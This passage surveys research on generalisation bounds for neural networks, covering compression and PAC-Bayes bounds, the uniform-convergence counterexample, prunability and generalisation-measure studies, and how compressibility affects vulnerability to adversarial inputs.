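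Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, tested this idea on PAC-Bayes bounds. These are related to compression bounds, but they replace the description length with the divergence between a distribution over weights chosen after training and one fixed beforehand. Rescaling a single unit can make this divergence arbitrarily large. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest divergence when the fixed distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero.

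They applied it to fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and to a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 5.2 million. The best rescaling typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. A bound based on paths, which rescaling does not change, would be at least as tight, but they found it impractical to compute beyond toy cases.

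This reply fully defends premise 3, because the bound does not depend on which version of the network training produced. It is a weaker defence of premise 2, because a heavy tail may indicate a version that compresses well, but in the two-unit example it led to a compressed network that always outputs zero. The bound requires a compressed network that still fits the training data, and a heavy tail alone cannot guarantee that.

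## Can a network be compressible and generalise badly, or the reverse?

A network that gives the same answer for every input is as compressible as possible. With ten equally common classes and 50,000 training examples, the counting formula limits the gap between its training and test error to 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the network is wrong on 90% of both the training data and new data. Compressibility can therefore guarantee good performance only when the training error is also low.

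A network that has a short description and fits its training data will also do well on new data from the same source, except with the small probability δ that the bound allows. Apparent counterexamples use a weaker sense of "compressible". Half the weights can be removed from networks that fit random labels, but describing the rest still takes far too many bits for a useful bound. The digit network whose test accuracy collapsed late in training had a spectrum that could be truncated with little relative error in the weights, but that does not provide a short description that still fits the data.

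### Generalising without a short description

A compression bound is only an upper limit on the generalisation gap, so a long description doesn't imply a large gap. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, must store the whole training set. For CIFAR-10 that takes about 154 megabytes, and the bound is vacuous for descriptions of 18 kilobytes or more. The classifier can still do well if images of the same class resemble each other.

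*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives an example in which an accurate classifier has no short description. Each input has two parts, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first part, x₁ = 2yu, encodes the label, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The second part, x₂, consists of D Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label.

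The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step of size 1 for each example gives

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

After training, w₁ holds the learned signal and w₂ holds the memorised noise. The table shows what each part contributes to the output for D = 1,000n, where positive values are contributions towards the correct label.

| Input | From w₁ | From w₂ | Total |
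|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| A new example | 4 | Random, with standard deviation 1 | About 4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and only about 0.004% of new examples wrong. But if we replace x₂ with −x₂ in every training example, the same classifier gets them all wrong. This reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original, since Gaussian noise is as likely to take the value −x₂ as x₂.

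The classifier therefore has no short description. A classifier chosen in advance, with an error of 0.004%, would get all n examples of a random dataset wrong with probability about 0.00004ⁿ. A code of at most ℓ bits can describe at most 2^ℓ classifiers, so the probability that any accurate one among them gets every example wrong is at most about 2^ℓ · 0.00004ⁿ. Yet the trained classifier almost always gets every example in its own reversed set wrong. A code that can describe it must therefore use more than 14 bits per training example, about five times the length at which the square-root bound becomes vacuous.

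### Which bounds the construction defeats

Nagarajan and Kolter used their example to challenge *uniform convergence*, the method behind most generalisation bounds. A two-sided uniform bound limits the difference between true error and training error, in either direction, for all classifiers in a class at once. One may exclude a small share δ of possible training sets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter chose the smallest class that could work, containing only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining datasets. Whichever datasets one excludes, some dataset remains together with its reversed version. The classifier trained on the first has almost no true error but an error of 100% on the second, so the bound must allow a difference of nearly 100%.

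This argument does not apply to bounds for a compressed classifier. Setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with very few weights, a low true error and a good bound. The original classifier also counts as compressible by Arora and colleagues' definition. If we multiply w₁ by 9 and set w₂ to zero, the output on every training example is 36 with the correct sign, which is typically within 5 of the original output when there are 50,000 examples. Their main theorem gives a correct guarantee for the compressed classifier and none for the original. The argument also does not apply to description-length bounds for pruned or quantised networks, for the same reason.

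This limitation also applies to bounds that cover the original network through two-sided uniform convergence, including those based on weight norms, such as the low-rank bound. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far true error exceeds training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the two standard ways of applying them to a single fixed network are in effect two-sided. In the example, one gives a limit of at least about 22% and the other a limit near 100%.

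The layer cushion μ does not help either. It is about 1.06/√n on the training examples, so the term 1/(μ²n) in the noise-stability bound stays near 0.9 however large n is. The method in *Bound to Disagree* does work well here, because the original and compressed classifiers would rarely differ on extra inputs.

The theorem concerns a linear classifier, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. The network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, after training on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although they had the same distribution as the original data.

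Standard bounds also failed to track test error on handwritten digits. In fully connected networks trained with a batch size of 1, the product of the layers' largest singular values grew roughly in proportion to n, the number of training examples. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell, but more slowly than test error. The rise at batch size 1 is a more serious fault than a large constant, because those bounds got worse as more data improved the network.

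### How defenders of uniform convergence reply

Uniform convergence fails here because the training error on the reversed set is far above the true error, but a generalisation guarantee only has to rule out a training error far below it. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay or another explicit penalty.

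Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a simpler substitute g for the trained classifier f. The gap of f is the sum of three average differences:

1. the true error of f minus the true error of g;
2. the gap of g;
3. the training error of g minus the training error of f.

In the example, let g be the classifier without w₂. The first difference is about 0.004%, but showing this takes a separate calculation about Gaussian noise. Uniform convergence bounds the second difference, and the third is zero because both classifiers fit the training data. The reply therefore keeps uniform convergence as part of the explanation, but not all of it.

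Negrea and colleagues use the same method for linear regression with more weights than examples. The trained model fits noisy targets exactly, and they prove that any uniform bound for it must exceed 1.5 times the lowest achievable error. They substitute the model that training would have produced from noise-free targets. This substitute has a higher training error on the noisy data but belongs to a class for which uniform convergence works. The noise-free targets are unknown, so nobody could build the substitute, but the proof only requires that it exist.

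Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks resemble the linear classifier they analyse, with a simple overall fit and many tiny irregularities around the training points. Compression may work because it removes these irregularities. If so, compressibility would help explain why a network generalises, even though the bound applies only to the compressed network and not to the original.

### Does prunability predict the gap?

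Kuhn and colleagues tested the relationship empirically in 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured each network's prunability, the fraction of weights left when pruning begins to raise the training loss. They then ranked the networks by prunability and by generalisation gap, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

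Prunability had an overall τ of 0.65, so it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly. The number of weights left after pruning, which is closer to the quantity used in a compression bound, had a τ of only 0.04. A measure based on the training examples' distance from the class boundaries did better than prunability, with a τ of 0.81.

The correlation was much weaker when only one training setting varied.

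| Setting varied | τ between prunability and the gap |
|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 |
| Depth | 0.23 |
| Width | 0.16 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 |
| Average of the five | 0.22 |

Dropout could explain a correlation between prunability and the generalisation gap even if neither affects the other. It trains the network to work with parts missing, and it also tends to reduce the gap. Weight decay can change the gap without making the network any easier to prune, in which case the correlation disappears.

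One setting can produce most of a high overall correlation. Suppose that a set of networks has three dropout rates in equal numbers, and that dropout dominates both rankings. About two thirds of all pairs differ in dropout rate, and a measure that detects only dropout orders all of those correctly. If it guesses on the remaining third, its overall τ is 0.67. Its average over five settings is only 0.20, because its τ is 1 for dropout and 0 for the other four. Prunability had similar scores, 0.65 overall and 0.22 on average, though it did carry some information about depth and width.

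Kuhn and colleagues also used a statistical test of how much a measure helps predict the generalisation gap when up to two of the training settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, prunability scored 0.03 and the boundary-distance measure 0.18. They conclude that a direct causal link from prunability to the gap is less likely.

In a further test on CIFAR-100, test loss fell, rose and fell again as networks became wider. Prunability followed this pattern better than the other measures did. Its τ was 0.36 for test loss, but only 0.13 for the share of wrong answers.

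### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

The method of varying one setting at a time comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 generalisation measures. For the main analysis, they used 2,187 planned combinations of seven settings with three values each, and stopped training at the same loss every time so that differences in fit could not explain the generalisation gap.

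| Measure | Overall τ | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with the product of largest singular values | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| A measure that detects only depth | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap plus a random error of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. For scale, the last row shows that even estimates of each gap accurate to within about two percentage points would score only 0.49 in the second column. The bound containing the product of singular values, which also appears in the low-rank compression bound, ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not, whichever setting varied. The path norm, which is related to the path scores used in pruning, had a τ of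 0.93 across depths but only 0.05 across learning rates.

An average can hide complete failures. A measure that is always right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of 10%, but a theory that implies the measure should hold has failed in the tenth case. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) therefore looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures, each comparison between two networks that differed in one setting and were trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

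Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction. One measure based on flatness worked when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data.

This standard is severe because a measure fails it with a single bad case. Random variation also makes the comparisons difficult. Dziugaite and colleagues could use only 328 of their 4,000 comparisons of width, because in the rest the generalisation gap changed too little to measure. They argue that the useful result is where each measure fails, since that shows the limits of the theory behind it.

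More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that training changes with little effect on a network's test error can greatly alter a generalisation measure. They trained a ResNet-50 on images of clothing. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training data grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend, although the test errors were similar. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes but gave almost the same value for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis extend their criticism to the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, arguing that a tight bound need not explain generalisation.

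### Description length and the shape of the loss

Researchers have also asked whether compressibility measures how much a network has learned. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects description length to *singular learning theory*, the theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

The connection is the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within a small error ε of the best ones. If these settings fill a large share of the space of weights, specifying one takes few bits, because low precision is enough. As ε shrinks, the volume falls roughly as ε^c, where c is the *learning coefficient*. For two weights and the error w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so c = 1. If the error is only w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so c = ½, and w₂ needs no bits because it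 doesn't affect the error.

With n training examples, the best precision is an ε of about 1/n. Describing the model then takes about c · ln n nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), apart from smaller terms, and Urdshals and colleagues prove that a suitable code achieves this. For 50,000 examples, each unit of c adds about 15.6 bits. If the formula were accurate at that size, c would have to be below about 9,200 for the square-root bound to be non-vacuous. In an ordinary statistical model c is half the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a great deal of redundancy to bring c that low.

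The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and nobody can calculate c directly for a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimated c for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, and for quantisation the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This supports using compressibility as a measure of complexity, but it doesn't show that the less complex models had smaller generalisation gaps, which premise 3 also requires.

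### What average accuracy hides

A network with a correct guarantee of low average error can still perform badly for some people or cases. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a compressed network can lose half its accuracy on that group while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points, which is within the one-point loss that engineers usually accept.

Pruning methods that minimise average error can favour large errors on rare examples. Suppose one input to a layer equals 1 for 1% of examples and 0 for the rest, while another always equals 1. Removing a weight of 3 from the rare input adds 0.01 · 3² = 0.09 to the mean squared output error, while removing a weight of 0.5 from the common input adds 0.5² = 0.25. A rule that minimises this error would therefore remove the larger weight first, changing the output by 3 for every rare example, whereas a rule based only on weight size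 would remove the smaller weight first.

None of this conflicts with a compression bound, which limits the average error over all new data. If the average is at most 1%, the error on a group that makes up 1% of the data could still be 100%. One can apply the bound to the group alone, but then only the group's own training examples count. With 500 examples instead of 50,000, the network's compressed description must be a hundred times shorter to give the same guarantee, and the bound becomes vacuous once the description reaches about 180 bytes.

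### Compressibility and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, to change the network's answer. Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that some kinds of compressibility make networks easier to attack. They study networks whose weights concentrate in a few neurons or a few singular values, the kinds of compressibility that structured pruning and truncation exploit.

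For singular values, the mechanism follows from the definition of stable rank:

largest singular value = Frobenius norm / √(stable rank).

If two layers have the same Frobenius norm, the one with the lower stable rank stretches inputs more in at least one direction. Suppose a 400 × 400 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 20. If all its singular values equal 1, changing the input by a length of 0.5 in any direction changes the output by 0.5. If four singular values equal 10 and the rest are zero, the matrix can be compressed to rank 4 without error, but an attacker who picks the right direction can change the output by 5 with an input change of the same size. A change in a random direction has the same root-mean-square effect in both cases, so testing with ordinary noise would not reveal the difference.

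Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a bound on the extra loss that an attack can cause. For a layer of width h whose k largest singular values dominate, they show that

largest singular value ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) · (√h/k) · Frobenius norm,

where ε is the relative error, based on the plain sum of the singular values, from keeping only those k, and β is the relative drop from the largest to the kth. In the rank-4 example the limit is 100, although no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm of 20. The bound is therefore loose exactly where compressibility is greatest. It still ranked networks well. When they varied the rank of the layers in a small network, the correlation between their bound on the extra loss and the measured effect of attacks was 0.947.

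They then deliberately made networks more compressible while controlling the overall size of the weights. In a network for handwritten digits, accuracy under attack fell sharply as the singular values became more concentrated. The attacks also lined up more closely with the top singular directions, as the mechanism predicts. ResNet18 and vision transformers showed the same vulnerability. It persisted when training included attacked images, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and it carried over when features from a network trained on CIFAR-100 were used for CIFAR-10.

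One experiment separated the effects of weight size and weight concentration. Increasing the norm of the weights made networks easier to attack with changes tailored to each image. Concentrating the weights in a few neurons did this too, but also made networks vulnerable to a single change that works on many images.

The trade-off is less clear for pruning in general. Barsbey and colleagues cite earlier work that found moderate sparsity improved robustness and only extreme sparsity harmed it. In their own tests, a network trained to be compressible was less robust than an ordinary one before pruning, but more robust after heavy pruning, because heavy pruning badly degraded the ordinary network. Someone who has to deploy a small network may therefore prefer the compressible one.

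Attacks do not contradict compression bounds, because the bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data and are chosen independently of the network. An attacker chooses each input after examining the network. The counting argument can be extended to attacks by counting an example as wrong if any permitted change to it would fool the network. A network with a short enough description then has a small gap between its error under attack on training examples and on new ones. But if attacks succeed on most of the training examples, the network, like the constant network, has a small gap and a high error on new examples.
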